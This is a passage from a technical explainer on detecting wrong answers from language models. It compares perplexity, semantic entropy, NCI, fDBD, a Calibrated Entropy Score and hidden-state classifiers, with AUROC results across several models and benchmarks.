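- **The mean of the training features:** Both scores need it, but nobody can easily compute it. The researchers replaced it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible. In Llama-3.2-3B, whose last layer adds no constants to the logits, this point is zero.
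- **The number of classes:** Most tokens are never plausible, so their boundaries add noise. They used only the strongest alternatives, typically the top 100 or 1,000.
- **The length of the answer:** They averaged the score over all the tokens.

With a feature mean of zero, NCI is the top logit divided by the length of the feature vector. For each alternative token, fDBD becomes the cosine of the angle between the features and the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors. Doubling the features would double every logit and raise MSP, but would leave NCI and fDBD unchanged. So although both scores come from OOD detection, here they measure confidence without regard to feature length, not distance from the training data.

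The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers to common-sense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA). Semantic entropy was calculated from three samples per question.

| Score | Llama-3.2-3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen-2.5-7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.2 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 61.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.6 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 69.6 |
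| NCI | 66.1 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| fDBD | 69.2 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 77.2 | 78.2 |

The gains over perplexity are between 2 and 11 points. Semantic entropy does poorly, probably because two valid solutions to the same problem can look very different. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, NCI had an AUROC of 68.2 with Llama, compared with 63.8 for perplexity. The advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where an answer may be only a few tokens long.

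### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Perplexity averages over the whole answer, which can hide a single uncertain word. If 19 tokens in a 20-token answer have an entropy of 0.05 nats and the one that names a date has 1.5, the mean is only 0.12, the same as if every token had an entropy of 0.12.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, therefore use the maximum as well. Let F(h) be the share of tokens in a set of reference answers whose entropy is at most h. The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) is

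CES = √[F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)]

If the mean is higher than 60% of the reference entropies and the maximum is higher than 95%, CES is √(0.60 × 0.95), or 0.75. A high CES suggests an error. The reference answers can be those a judge has marked correct, or all the answers available.

The researchers tested ten models on eight sets of questions, including trivia, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Six were open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, such as Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and four were OpenAI models: GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used GPT-4.1-nano to judge which answers were wrong.

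CES ranked among the best of 17 methods, but it barely beat perplexity on the two models that the researchers present as representative. Averaged over the eight sets, CES had an AUROC of 0.665 with Llama-3-8B and 0.678 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.660 and 0.674 for perplexity and 0.637 and 0.578 for semantic entropy. The study built the reference from the same answers it used to test the score, but this probably made little difference, since the version without correctness labels did just as well.

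Villani and colleagues also prove that the error rates of CES approach zero as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the tokens' entropies are independent and that wrong answers have a higher average and a higher maximum entropy than right ones. They acknowledge that when a model is confidently wrong, its entropies may look the same as for a correct answer, in which case no test based on those entropies can work.

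### What hidden states add to the output

Like image features, a language model's hidden states may contain information about errors that a distance score misses but a classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong can find. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) examines how much such a classifier adds to the information already available from the output.

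They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model read the description of an attack technique or a software weakness and had to supply its official identifier. The other task was multiple choice. Their baseline combined the answer, its length and format, the full text or chosen option, the prompt, and the probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They then added a score from a classifier trained on the hidden states:

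| Task and model | Hidden states alone | Output baseline | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended, Llama | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On the open-ended task, extracting Qwen's hidden states differently also raised its gain to 0.004. On multiple choice, Llama's output usually included an explanation of its choice, which the baseline in the table ignored. Including the explanation in the baseline reduced Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

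Hidden states looked most impressive on the open-ended task, but adding them to the baseline improved the score least there. Much of this is a ceiling effect, because a baseline of 0.971 leaves only 0.029 to gain. In all four rows, adding hidden states closed between 14% and 24% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

The open-ended task counts an answer as wrong only if the identifier doesn't exist in the official catalogue, so a real identifier for the wrong technique passes as correct. On Qwen's answers, a classifier given only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same identifiers could appear in both its training and test data. In the multiple-choice task, which compares each answer with the right one, the best combined detector still ranked about 15% of the pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order.
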